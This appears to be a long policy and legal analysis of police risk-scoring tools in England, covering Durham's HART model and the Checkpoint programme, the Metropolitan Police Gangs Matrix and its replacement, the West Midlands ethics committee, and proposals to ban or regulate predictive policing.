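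Durham could have relied on custody officers' forecasts alone. These were almost as accurate as HART's overall, and officers could make them without creating a score. They would also have excluded fewer people from Checkpoint as high risk. In the first 888 cases of the blind exercise, officers forecast moderate risk for 102 of the 134 people whom HART labelled high. Durham would have answered that HART was more consistent and better at identifying low-risk people, though identifying low-risk people did not help the force choose people for Checkpoint.

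Under a rule that let HART's forecasts only widen eligibility, a moderate label could make someone eligible, but a high or low label could not exclude a person whom the officer thought suitable. In the 888 cases, HART's label alone would have made 503 people eligible. Accepting a moderate forecast from either HART or the officer would have raised the number to 713. The programme would have needed about 42% more places, assuming that the other entry criteria reduced both groups by the same proportion. The rule would also have admitted the 102 people whom HART rated high and officers rated moderate. At the 2013 rate, police would have arrested about a third of them for a serious offence within two years.

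Lord Reed's warning that a judge can nearly always imagine a slightly milder measure would have helped Durham against the first two alternatives, but less against the last, which removes the main harm that HART could do to an individual. To reject that alternative, the force would have had to show that it had too few places or that the risk to the public was too great. A small pilot could have tested either claim.

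### The fair balance and the man in case 6

The harm to individuals is easiest to see in one of Urwin's case studies. Case 6 was a 22-year-old man who first came to police attention over a theft in 2006. Between 2007 and 2012 police arrested him for offences including burglary, arson, criminal damage and racially aggravated criminal damage. In 2013 he received a fixed penalty for a public order offence, and later that year police arrested him for another. Durham's records listed 15 earlier offences, 14 against property and two violent (at least one must have counted as both), along with nine custody events and 20 intelligence reports.

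When Urwin ran the man's record through HART, 248 trees voted high, 242 moderate and 19 low. The man was therefore labelled high risk by six votes, and the label would have changed if four trees had switched from high to moderate. Most of the trees, 261 of 509, did not forecast a serious offence. Urwin found no new arrest in the two years that followed.

A court convicted him of the public order offence. If the tool had been live under Durham's later rules, the six votes would have barred him from Checkpoint through the trial route, whatever his other circumstances. With a moderate label, he would still have had to meet the other criteria and then be randomly assigned to the programme or the control group, but he would have had a real prospect of ending the year without another conviction.

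Urwin chose this case to illustrate a close vote, so it is not typical, but false alarms of this kind were fairly common. At the 2013 rate, about 400 of the 3,292 high-risk labels that Durham gave while HART was in use would have gone to people whom police did not arrest again within two years. Nobody knows how many of those people met the other criteria for Checkpoint.

Durham could have replied that the man had admitted nothing that entitled him to special treatment, that he had a long record, and that a court found him guilty. It could also have argued that nobody has a right to avoid prosecution, so the force had only withheld an offer. Finally, it could have said that most people labelled high risk did reoffend, and that the public might reasonably object if the police deferred the prosecution of someone who then committed a robbery.

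But the benefit to the public of excluding people with high labels is also uncertain. Unlike remand, exclusion from Checkpoint does not keep a dangerous person locked up. The person usually goes to court and, if the offence is minor, returns home. If prosecution does less than Checkpoint to stop people reoffending, as the trial suggests for people with moderate labels, excluding a high-risk person could have made a serious offence more likely. The trial did not include anyone with a high label, so there is no evidence either way.

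In Bridges, the Court of Appeal held that a negligible effect on each person scanned did not become weightier because many people were scanned. Yeung and Harkens think courts should consider a tool's scale and opacity when they assess proportionality, as the judges in SyRI did. A judge assessing HART would not have needed to settle that disagreement, because losing a chance to avoid a conviction was serious even for one person.

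The scoring could probably have passed the fair balance test if Durham had controlled the data and told people about it. The automatic exclusion of people with a high label is much harder to defend. It imposed a definite disadvantage for a public benefit that nobody had measured, and in close cases a few votes among the model's decision trees determined whether someone was excluded.

### Technical choices as legal choices

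Yeung and Harkens mainly argue that developers settle legal questions when they make choices that look purely technical. They examine four steps in building a tool: choosing data to stand for the truth, training the model, testing it, and designing the screen that shows officials the result. They argue that lawyers should take part in every step, because developers usually see the law as someone else's concern.

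Yeung and Harkens's first example is the choice of outcome. A public body must use a power for the purpose it was given for and consider only relevant matters. If the law asks whether someone will offend and the tool forecasts whether police will arrest them, the official may be relying on an irrelevant answer. Yeung and Harkens therefore want developers to call such tools "arrest predictors". The argument is strong for bail, where a statute sets the question. It is weaker for Checkpoint, because the force set its own entry criteria and could have included the risk of arrest. Even so, officers who saw "high" would naturally have taken it as a forecast of offending rather than arrest.

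Yeung and Harkens's second example is how HART weighs different errors. Criminal trials accept that some guilty people will go free so that courts convict fewer innocent ones. Durham did the opposite when it treated a missed serious offence as worse than a false alarm. Yeung and Harkens call it disturbing that HART's designers did not mention the presumption of innocence when they explained this choice. They conclude that the choice unjustifiably violated that right.

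That conclusion probably goes too far. The presumption protects people against a finding of guilt without proof, and HART was not used to decide whether the person was guilty of the current allegation. English law also does not require proof beyond reasonable doubt for every preventive decision. A court may refuse bail if there are substantial grounds for believing that the person would offend while released. Their narrower criticism, that the error costs did not suit the way Durham used the label, is more convincing.

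The cut-offs between labels raise a similar problem. Kent and colleagues describe any threshold as ultimately arbitrary, because people just above and just below it pose almost the same risk but receive different treatment. If HART had reported the votes in case 6 instead of a single word, an officer would have seen that high and moderate were almost tied. But Kent and colleagues warn that officers would find such figures harder to interpret without training and might invent their own cut-offs.

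Yeung and Harkens also object to using a model for decisions that affect people's rights unless its developers can plausibly explain why each predictor should predict the outcome. This would be easy for HART's data on past offending but hard for its postcode and Mosaic codes, since the only obvious explanations are poverty, policing or something else about an area that the individual did not choose.

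The best answer to these criticisms is Kent and colleagues' argument that researchers can measure an algorithm's consistency and accuracy much more easily than those of unaided judgement. In Durham, for example, Urwin could calculate how many false alarms HART made for each serious offence it missed, but nobody knew what trade-off each custody officer was making. Yeung and Harkens could criticise Durham's error costs only because Urwin had published them.

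This advantage applies to decisions as a whole, but it is often reversed for a single person. Officers can explain their own decisions, as Big Brother Watch pointed out, whereas an officer who had followed HART could only have repeated its risk label. Public figures on the model's errors would not have told the man in case 6 why he fell on the unfavourable side of the threshold.

### Data protection law for the police

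Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 sets rules for police work that are separate from the UK General Data Protection Regulation, which ordinary organisations follow. Part 3 took effect in May 2018, when HART was already in use. Police must process personal data lawfully and fairly, for a specific purpose, and collect no more than they need. They must keep it accurate and hold it no longer than necessary. As far as possible, they must also distinguish facts from personal assessments, and suspects from people whom a court has convicted.

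HART was hard to reconcile with the last two requirements, because its predictors included unproven intelligence reports and allegations, such as the attempted murder arrest in Urwin's fifth case study. The model's label mixed suspicion with proof, and nobody could separate them from the label alone. Durham could have replied that the underlying records kept them distinct and that officers could look them up, but the label itself would still have mixed them.

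Part 3 also regulates decisions that a computer makes without any real human input, and Parliament has recently relaxed those rules. The table covers the whole period since HART went live.

| Date of the decision | Rule on solely automated decisions | What the affected person could do |
|---|---|---|
| Before 25 May 2018, under the Data Protection Act 1998 | Lawful, although a person could object in advance | The organisation normally had to tell the person, who then had 21 days to ask for reconsideration |
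| 25 May 2018 to 4 February 2026, under Part 3 as first enacted | Unlawful if the decision was significant and adverse, unless the law required or authorised it | The force had to give written notice, and the person had a month to ask for reconsideration or a new decision |
| From 5 February 2026, under Part 3 as amended | Lawful with safeguards; special limits apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as data about ethnicity or health | The force must give information, allow the person to make representations and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request |

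The middle row reflects the Data Protection Act 2018 before the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the relevant sections. Under the 2025 Act's sixth commencement regulations, made in January 2026, the new rules apply only to decisions from 5 February onwards, so HART's decisions remain subject to the older law.

Under the amended Data Protection Act 2018, a force can withhold the safeguards when this is necessary, for example to avoid harming the prevention, investigation or prosecution of crime. It must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, says in *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* that the change allows police to make significant automated decisions in more circumstances. A force that introduced HART today would therefore have more freedom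 to automate than Durham had in 2018.

### When the officer's decision is more than a formality

These rules apply only if no person is meaningfully involved. The ICO's *Right not to be subject to automated decision making*, guidance on the older police rules, describes solely automated decisions with adverse outcomes as rare in law enforcement. On that view, a tool that advises a custody officer falls outside the rules. Yeung and Harkens find this inadequate and think that anyone seriously affected by a tool's recommendation should be able to contest it.

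The amended Act contains the clearest statutory guidance so far. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. European regulators took a similar approach in their 2017 guidance on the civil rule, under which the person overseeing a decision needs the authority and competence to change it. The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in SCHUFA, a December 2023 case about credit scores. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation that receives it relies on it heavily. That ruling does not bind British courts, though they may take it into account.

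Durham's custody officers made the charging decision, but it is less clear whether they decided who was eligible for Checkpoint. The trial's rules admitted only people with a moderate label. If the software screened people while its forecasts were still hidden from officers, as the force's dates imply, then no officer considered whether a person with a high or low label was suitable. Those people would have been excluded automatically, and Durham would probably have had to tell them so under the 1998 Act.

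The force could have argued that missing an optional programme did not affect a person significantly, because prosecution was the normal course and chance would have excluded many eligible people anyway. A court might well have disagreed, because a criminal conviction can harm someone's job prospects.

Whether officers still used their own judgement once they could see the label depended on how often and why they departed from it, which Durham does not seem to have published. An override rate close to zero would have suggested that the officer's decision was a formality, while a higher rate, with recorded reasons, would have been better evidence of judgement. It would also have helped to know how much time officers had, whether they checked national records, and whether they understood which information HART had already taken into account.

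Administrative law also requires a public body that adopts a policy to remain willing to consider exceptions. Oswald and colleagues insisted that HART would not "fetter" officers, the legal term for preventing them from using their discretion in this way. If officers had treated a high-risk label as decisive, a person could have challenged the refusal on that ground without relying on data protection or human rights law.

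### Notice and the right to challenge

None of these protections helps a person who does not know about the score, and it is unclear whether Durham told anyone individually. Part 3 did not clearly require it to, since for ordinary processing a force can meet much of its duty with general information, such as a privacy notice on its website. An arrested person could have asked for a copy of their data, which should have included the label unless an exemption applied, but few people in custody would think to ask for a forecast that nobody had mentioned.

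Yeung and Harkens argue that anyone whom a public decision seriously harms should receive reasons. They rely on Doody, a 1993 case in which the House of Lords decided that prisoners serving life sentences were entitled to know why a minister had set their minimum term. English law has no general duty to give reasons, and a refusal of diversion is much less serious than a longer life sentence. Still, fairness requires more when more is at stake, and losing a chance to avoid a criminal record is a substantial loss. Yeung and Harkens could not establish whether the forecast came with any explanation that custody officers could have passed on.

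They propose a public register of such tools, listing each tool's legal authority, the weights its builders assigned to errors and the people who chose those weights. A defence solicitor in Durham could have used it to learn about HART before advising a client. People would still have needed individual notice, because the register would not contain anyone's label.

Time limits would also have defeated most claims. A person normally has three months at most to seek judicial review and one year to sue under the Human Rights Act, although courts can extend both limits. The scale of HART's use became public only in 2022, after Durham had stopped using it, and by then most of the people it had scored would have needed a court's permission to bring a late claim.

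Since 19 June 2026, organisations including the police have had a statutory duty to deal with complaints about their use of personal data. Complaining is cheaper than going to court, but people can only complain about a score they know about.

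## Risk scores in London, the West Midlands and other forces

The Metropolitan Police adopted the Gangs Violence Matrix across London in 2012, after the riots of August 2011. The Matrix was a list of people the force believed to be in street gangs, with a score for each. By August 2017 it had grown to about 3,800 people. A musician who only suspected that the police had scored him took the force to court, and in November 2022 it conceded that it had run the Matrix unlawfully.

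### How a name reached the Gangs Matrix

Durham scored people who had been arrested, while police in London scored people they had judged to be gang members. Police officers and staff in councils, schools and health services could propose names. The Metropolitan Police required reliable intelligence from more than one source to confirm that a person was a gang member. It defined a gang as a fairly durable, mostly street-based group of young people who see themselves as a group, are seen by others as one, and engage in a range of crime and violence.

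A person could be listed without having committed an offence. Yeung and Harkens report that the supporting intelligence could include being related to someone on the list, being stopped by police while with them, or sharing social media posts about a gang. Two reports of the same friendship might therefore have satisfied the rule, even though the second added little evidence.

The police then scored each person. Arditti and Bryant (2018), in *The Matrix Reloaded?*, describe a formula that gave points for past arrests, convictions and intelligence about violence or weapons, with one of the highest weights for suspected homicide. People at risk of becoming victims also received a victim score. The total put each person in a red, amber or green category. The formula used a rolling 12 months of data, so a person could drop from red to green overnight when an event became more than 12 months old.

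People probably chose the score's weights, although Yeung and Harkens write that it was "believed" to involve machine learning. Arditti, who worked for the force, and Bryant discuss machine learning only as a future opportunity. They also suggest comparing people's past grades with their later offending to devise a more reliable scoring system, advice that would make little sense if a program had already derived the weights from such data.

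The Matrix used a simple formula, but the Metropolitan Police refused to give Computer Weekly details of its scoring method and seems never to have published a test of whether red labels predicted violence better than green ones. Urwin had published far more about HART, a much more complicated model.

Being on the list also mattered more than the score. Amnesty International found in 2018 that about 40% of those listed had a score of zero. Arditti and Bryant reply that zero scores were meant to identify people who had links to a gang but had not been drawn into its violence. Even so, a green label did not take anyone off the list. Police stopped and searched listed people more often than the general population, and the force shared their names with other public bodies.

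### Race and the list

The Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime (MOPAC), which oversees the Metropolitan Police, compared people on the force's Gangs Violence Matrix with people whom the police had charged or otherwise proceeded against. Its *Review of the Metropolitan Police Service Gangs Violence Matrix* (2022) gives the 2021 figures for people under 25.

| Londoners under 25 | Share who were Black |
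|---|---|
| All residents | 22% |
| Proceeded against for serious wounding | 45% |
| Proceeded against for murder | 67% |
| Proceeded against for personal robbery | 69% |
| Proceeded against for firing a lethal gun | 75% |
| New additions to the Matrix | 70% |
| Everyone on the Matrix | 76% |

Black people were heavily over-represented on the Matrix compared with their share of people accused of serious wounding, but there was almost no gap compared with their share of people accused of firing a gun. Shootings are arguably the closest match for a gang database, because the police linked gangs to 81% of the 2021 incidents in which someone was shot, compared with 15% of knife injuries to people under 25. But the police also decided which incidents to flag as gang-related, so the comparison is partly circular.

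MOPAC's statistical model estimated how each of 24 factors affected the chance of being on the list, holding the others constant. Having been a robbery suspect made inclusion 4.8 times as likely, offending in groups 4.2 times and being Black 1.9 times. Offending history was the strongest predictor, as MOPAC stressed, but race should have made no difference once the model had allowed for a person's record. Gang membership was not among the reported factors and might explain some of the difference, since the model accounted for only 30% of the variation in who was listed.

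The force said the Matrix's results showed that it saved lives. Among 7,000 people who had been on it, convictions, cautions and warnings rose before the police listed them, fell sharply while they were listed and kept falling after they came off. But police probably listed many people when their offending was at its height, so some fall was likely anyway, and more than a third of those listed in 2021 were in custody, where they had less chance to offend. According to Awate Suleiman, the musician who later sued, MOPAC's researchers said they had allowed for people growing older, but he did not believe that this explained the improvement. The force seems never to have tested the Matrix in a randomised trial like Checkpoint's.

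### The Information Commissioner's notice

The ICO began investigating in October 2017, after Amnesty raised concerns. In November 2018 it issued an enforcement notice that gave the Metropolitan Police six months to comply with data protection law. In its summary of the case, *Metropolitan Police gangs matrix*, the ICO accepts that tackling violent gang crime was a valid purpose. The force broke the law by failing to distinguish properly between victims and offenders and by sharing the list too widely.

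Computer Weekly's *ICO finds Metropolitan Police's Gangs Matrix seriously breaches data protection laws* quotes the ICO's notice as saying that the force's sharing of the list went "beyond what is reasonably necessary". Recipients included housing associations, schools, jobcentres and the border authorities. Some people discovered that they were on the list only when an employer turned them away or a council threatened to evict them. According to Amnesty's Oliver Feeley-Sprague, one borough emailed its list to everyone due at a meeting, while another only projected it on a screen. Under the proportionality test, projecting the list was a less intrusive method already available to the force, which did not require its officers to use it.

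The ICO also found that the force had never assessed the Matrix's effect on equality. Local Government Lawyer's *ICO says Metropolitan Police have complied with Gangs Matrix enforcement notice* reports that some boroughs kept informal lists of people they had removed from the Matrix and continued to monitor them.

MOPAC's *Review of the Metropolitan Police Service Gangs Violence Matrix* (2021) describes the reforms to the matrix. The force stopped circulating lists, trained its officers, began monthly audits of who had opened the database, and reviewed everyone in the green category, removing 488 people. MOPAC also asked the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the national equality regulator, to help with the reforms. The commission declined because it might later have to take action against the force and needed to stay impartial.

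The ICO was satisfied by February 2020 and discharged its notice. But in October 2021, 80% of the people on the Matrix were still Black, as in 2018, and about 65% still had green labels. The notice had required the force to handle its data properly and to consider equality, but not to reach any particular ethnic balance, so the ICO's approval did not settle whether the Matrix was compatible with Article 8 or free of discrimination.

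### The claim and the settlement

The campaign group Liberty brought a judicial review on behalf of Suleiman and UNJUST UK, a group that challenges discrimination in the justice system. Suleiman had spent more than 30 months trying to find out whether he was on the Matrix. After he started legal proceedings, the force finally told him that he was not on it.

The Metropolitan Police settled the legal challenge to its Gangs Matrix a week before the hearing. Liberty's *Met to overhaul 'racist' Gangs Matrix after landmark legal challenge* (2022) reports that the force admitted operating the Matrix unlawfully and breaching the right to private and family life. It also accepted that Black people were disproportionately represented and that its attempts to change this had failed. The force agreed to tell people who asked whether they had been listed, and could refuse only for limited reasons that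 the ICO could review.

Metropolitan Police's *Gangs Violence Matrix to be redesigned as focus on tackling violence continues* (2022) mentions the agreement but not the admission, and presents the removal of more than 1,100 people as a response to MOPAC's review. Those people made up 65% of the list, so the force had removed nearly everyone with a green label. It had kept most of them on the list after the 2019 review, which was meant to establish whether they belonged there.

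Because the force settled, no judge ruled on the Matrix. The force's admission is embarrassing for other forces but does not bind them, and it is still unclear how much ethnic disparity a court would accept or what evidence could justify it.

### What replaced the Matrix

The Metropolitan Police stopped using the Matrix on 13 February 2024, 15 months after the settlement. It switched to an existing tool, the Violence Harm Assessment, which scores people on police reports of knife crime, gun crime, aggravated burglary and homicide, and sometimes on intelligence. Gang membership is no longer the test for inclusion. The force says that scores from crime reports fall by a third after every 12 months, which avoids the Matrix's overnight drops, and that it weights intelligence by reliability.

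Some of the reforms respond directly to the criticisms of the Matrix. Katrina Ffrench, who founded UNJUST UK, and Louise Whitfield, Liberty's head of legal casework, are hostile to the new tool but accept that it is more systematic and that the force does not share the information with partner agencies. They object that 67% of the people on it in May 2024 were Black and that the force could not explain why.

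The proportion has since fallen. The Metropolitan Police's *Violence Harm Assessment figures* (2026) show 1,632 people as of 3 July 2026, of whom officers had recorded 61.8% as Black. In the same figures, 44.9% described themselves as Black, but another 14.9% had not stated their ethnicity, and the force counts people of mixed Black and white parentage separately. Including that group and excluding people who had not stated their ethnicity raises the self-described figure to 61%, close to the officer-recorded figure.

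The proportion of children, by contrast, has risen. In October 2021 the Matrix listed 154 people under 18, about 8% of the total. In July 2026 the new tool listed 452, or 28%, slightly more than the 445 on the Matrix before the force began removing children. The police may suspect these children of serious violence, which is a better reason for scoring someone than a friendship. But the fall in the number of listed children that MOPAC had reported since its first review has not lasted.

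People also join and leave the list quickly. Between March and July 2026, 770 people began to meet the criteria and 710 stopped meeting them. In most cases the force will not tell people that they are on the list, just as it does not tell people that they are under investigation. That comparison is reasonable for someone officers are actively investigating for a shooting, but weaker for someone whose score rests on an old report and is already declining.

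### The West Midlands models and their ethics committee

West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham and the surrounding area, and the region's elected police and crime commissioner set up an independent committee in 2019 to review the projects of the force's data analytics laboratory. Marion Oswald, who had led the Durham proposal for experimental proportionality, chaired it. The committee could only advise the chief constable, who made the decisions, but it published its papers and advice, so the public could see if the force ignored an objection.

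One early model estimated which known offenders were likely to move on to more harmful crimes, to help officers choose whom to supervise. The Guardian reported in April 2019 that the committee thought the proposal left many questions unanswered and had asked for more information. This is probably the delay that Grace thought might have prevented a defeat in court.

The committee made its firmest decision about a larger project, the National Data Analytics Solution. West Midlands Police led the project, and the Home Office funded it with at least £10 million to develop machine-learning tools for forces across England and Wales. One tool, Most Serious Violence, forecast whether a person would commit a first serious offence with a gun or knife within the next two years. WIRED UK reported in August 2020 that the developers had found a mistake in the code that defined the training data.

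The coding mistake had made the model look far more accurate than it was. The developers had expected 54 of every 100 people it flagged in the West Midlands, and 74 of every 100 in West Yorkshire, to go on to commit a first offence with a gun or knife. After they corrected the code, the figures fell to between 14 and 19 in the West Midlands and between 9 and 18 in West Yorkshire. Because such offences are rare, even these lower figures might have been much better than chance, but more than four in five of the people flagged would have been false alarms.

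The developers found the fault themselves, and the committee unanimously refused to support the project in its existing form. The force stopped developing that version, and no officer ever used it on a live case. Durham's model also performed worse than its builders had expected, but Durham Constabulary still used it for decisions about real people, and no outside body was responsible for asking whether it should.

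The comparison favours the West Midlands arrangement, with two reservations. Members of such a committee see only what the force submits. An ethics review of proposed models also does little to control other software that officers can use directly. In *Will AI tools make better police officers?*, Karanasios (2026) recounts how the same force relied on Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant, when it helped to stop supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from attending a match in Birmingham in November 2025. Copilot had invented a previous match against West Ham, and senior officers repeated the false claim to a safety group and to MPs.

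### How many forces score people

Amnesty International's February 2025 report *Automated Racism* found that 33 UK police forces had used predictive tools. Of these, 32 had forecast crime in particular places and 11 had forecast the behaviour of individuals. The figures include past use, so they can cover forces that have since abandoned their tools, as Durham did with HART.

Nobody seems to have repeated the count since, but newer evidence shows that the total depends heavily on what counts as a score. Kent and colleagues report that all 43 forces in England and Wales use the Active Risk Management System, or ARMS, to supervise registered sex offenders. Officers assess 11 factors, such as hostility and stable employment, combine them with the result of a statistical tool called Risk Matrix 2000, and give the person a high, medium or low priority, which affects how often officers visit. On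 a broad definition, therefore, every force scores some individuals, not just the 11 forces in the earlier count.

ARMS is easier to justify than HART because it is not a computer forecast and the people it covers have usually been convicted. But two officers can follow the guidance correctly and still rate the same man differently. An independent national evaluation published in 2020 found that quality varied between forces and that forces had not fully achieved the intended benefits, partly because the assessments took so much time. A ban limited to machine learning would not address these problems.

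Avon and Somerset Police also uses software called Qlik Sense to monitor how likely people are to reoffend, according to Karanasios. A Ministry of Justice study, commissioned by the prime minister's office in 2021, examined whether police data could improve forecasts of serious violence by people already on probation. Campaigners at the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, appear to be describing this study when they say the government is trying to predict who will become a killer.

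### What ministers and Parliament have done

In August 2025 the government announced a national crime-mapping prototype for England and Wales, with an initial £4 million and a target of nationwide use by 2030. The system is meant to forecast where crime will happen, not to label people, but Karanasios reports that it will combine police records with data from councils and social services and analyse patterns of behaviour. Because the map will use information about people, ministers would need firm rules to stop forces from using it to pick out individuals. Heavily policed areas also present the feedback problem HART's designers described.

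Ministers have been less willing to take responsibility for the scoring tools that forces already run, leaving each chief constable to answer for the force's own tool. In November 2025 an MP asked about the people on London's new list. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, replied in the Home Office's *Crimes of Violence* (2025) that the Home Office was not responsible for the database, and pointed to the force's own figures.

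Parliament has debated stricter rules without adopting them. The Green MP Siân Berry proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill in 2025 that would have banned automated predictions of who will offend, but the House of Commons passed the bill that June without it. In 2024 a backbench peer introduced a separate bill in the House of Lords that would require human oversight when public bodies use algorithms to make decisions, but backbench bills rarely become law without the government's support. Parliament did make one major change, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which gave the police more freedom to automate decisions.

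### A ban or regulation

Fair Trials and Amnesty want the government to ban predictive policing, including forecasts about individuals. Amnesty's position has hardened since 2018, when it asked the Metropolitan Police to dismantle the Matrix unless the force could bring it into line with human rights law. Its 2025 report called for a general ban on such systems.

Open Rights Group's *End Pre-Crime* campaign also seeks a ban. It argues that tools built on flawed police records lead to more racist policing and that people have a right to be "presumed innocent, not predicted guilty". On the same page, the group asks for a moratorium, a weaker demand because a government could lift it once satisfied with the safeguards.

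Supporters of a ban argue that better engineering cannot fix the bias in police records. The Matrix supports this view, because years of reviews and audits left the ethnic make-up of the list almost unchanged. But under a ban, officers would still have the same records when deciding without a score. A ban could also lead to more deaths if the tools work. Arditti and Bryant complained that Amnesty's 2018 report never explicitly mentioned the right to life, and argued that missing a dangerous person was at least as serious a mistake as wrongly listing a harmless one.

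A ban would also have to define what it covers. Since February 2025, the European Union has prohibited AI systems that predict whether a person will offend "based solely" on profiling or personality traits. That rule does not apply in England, and it is debatable whether it would have covered HART. The model produced its label entirely by profiling people, but most of its inputs recorded past offending and a custody officer made the final decision. The London Matrix, a formula whose weights people chose, might not have counted as AI. Campaigners who want to stop such databases would need a law about how the police use a score, however it is calculated.

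Although Liberty won the case against the Matrix, its *Demand Limits on Police AI* asks the government to ban only systems found to be unsafe or discriminatory. It also calls for binding rules on data, compulsory independent testing before and during use, a named person accountable for each decision, and a regulator to enforce the standards. Police would have to tell people affected enough to challenge a decision. HART would probably have failed the requirements on testing and on informing people. Liberty's rule that police cannot use what they cannot audit is harder to apply to HART, because a technician could have traced how it produced any label, but a defence solicitor could have made little of the result.

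Kent and colleagues, an Oxford-convened group that included employees of Thames Valley Police, start from the opposite presumption, that an imperfect tool is often better than none. They say they do not want to obstruct the use of such tools. But like Liberty, they want independent evaluation, and they see a growing case for a central body to evaluate tools and set minimum ethical standards.

Kent and colleagues differ most from Liberty on secrecy and compulsion. They accept that a force may have good reasons to keep its criteria secret, because people could hide or manipulate whatever triggers a high score. Liberty would give everyone affected a right to know, which conflicts with the Metropolitan Police's policy on its new list. One compromise would let an independent regulator see everything and decide when a force may withhold a score, much as the ICO agreed to do for people asking about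 the Matrix.

Powers to compel forces matter because forces can reject voluntary advice. Kent and colleagues describe a body that would help forces judge whether a tool was appropriate, and they would give local oversight committees the authority to order retraining. Liberty's regulator could enforce its standards against a force that disagreed. West Midlands Police accepted its committee's advice on the violence model, but the model was performing badly and officers did not yet rely on it. A force may be less willing to accept advice against a tool its officers value, as the Metropolitan Police valued the Matrix. The Metropolitan Police gave way only after a lawsuit, when the regulator had already closed its case.
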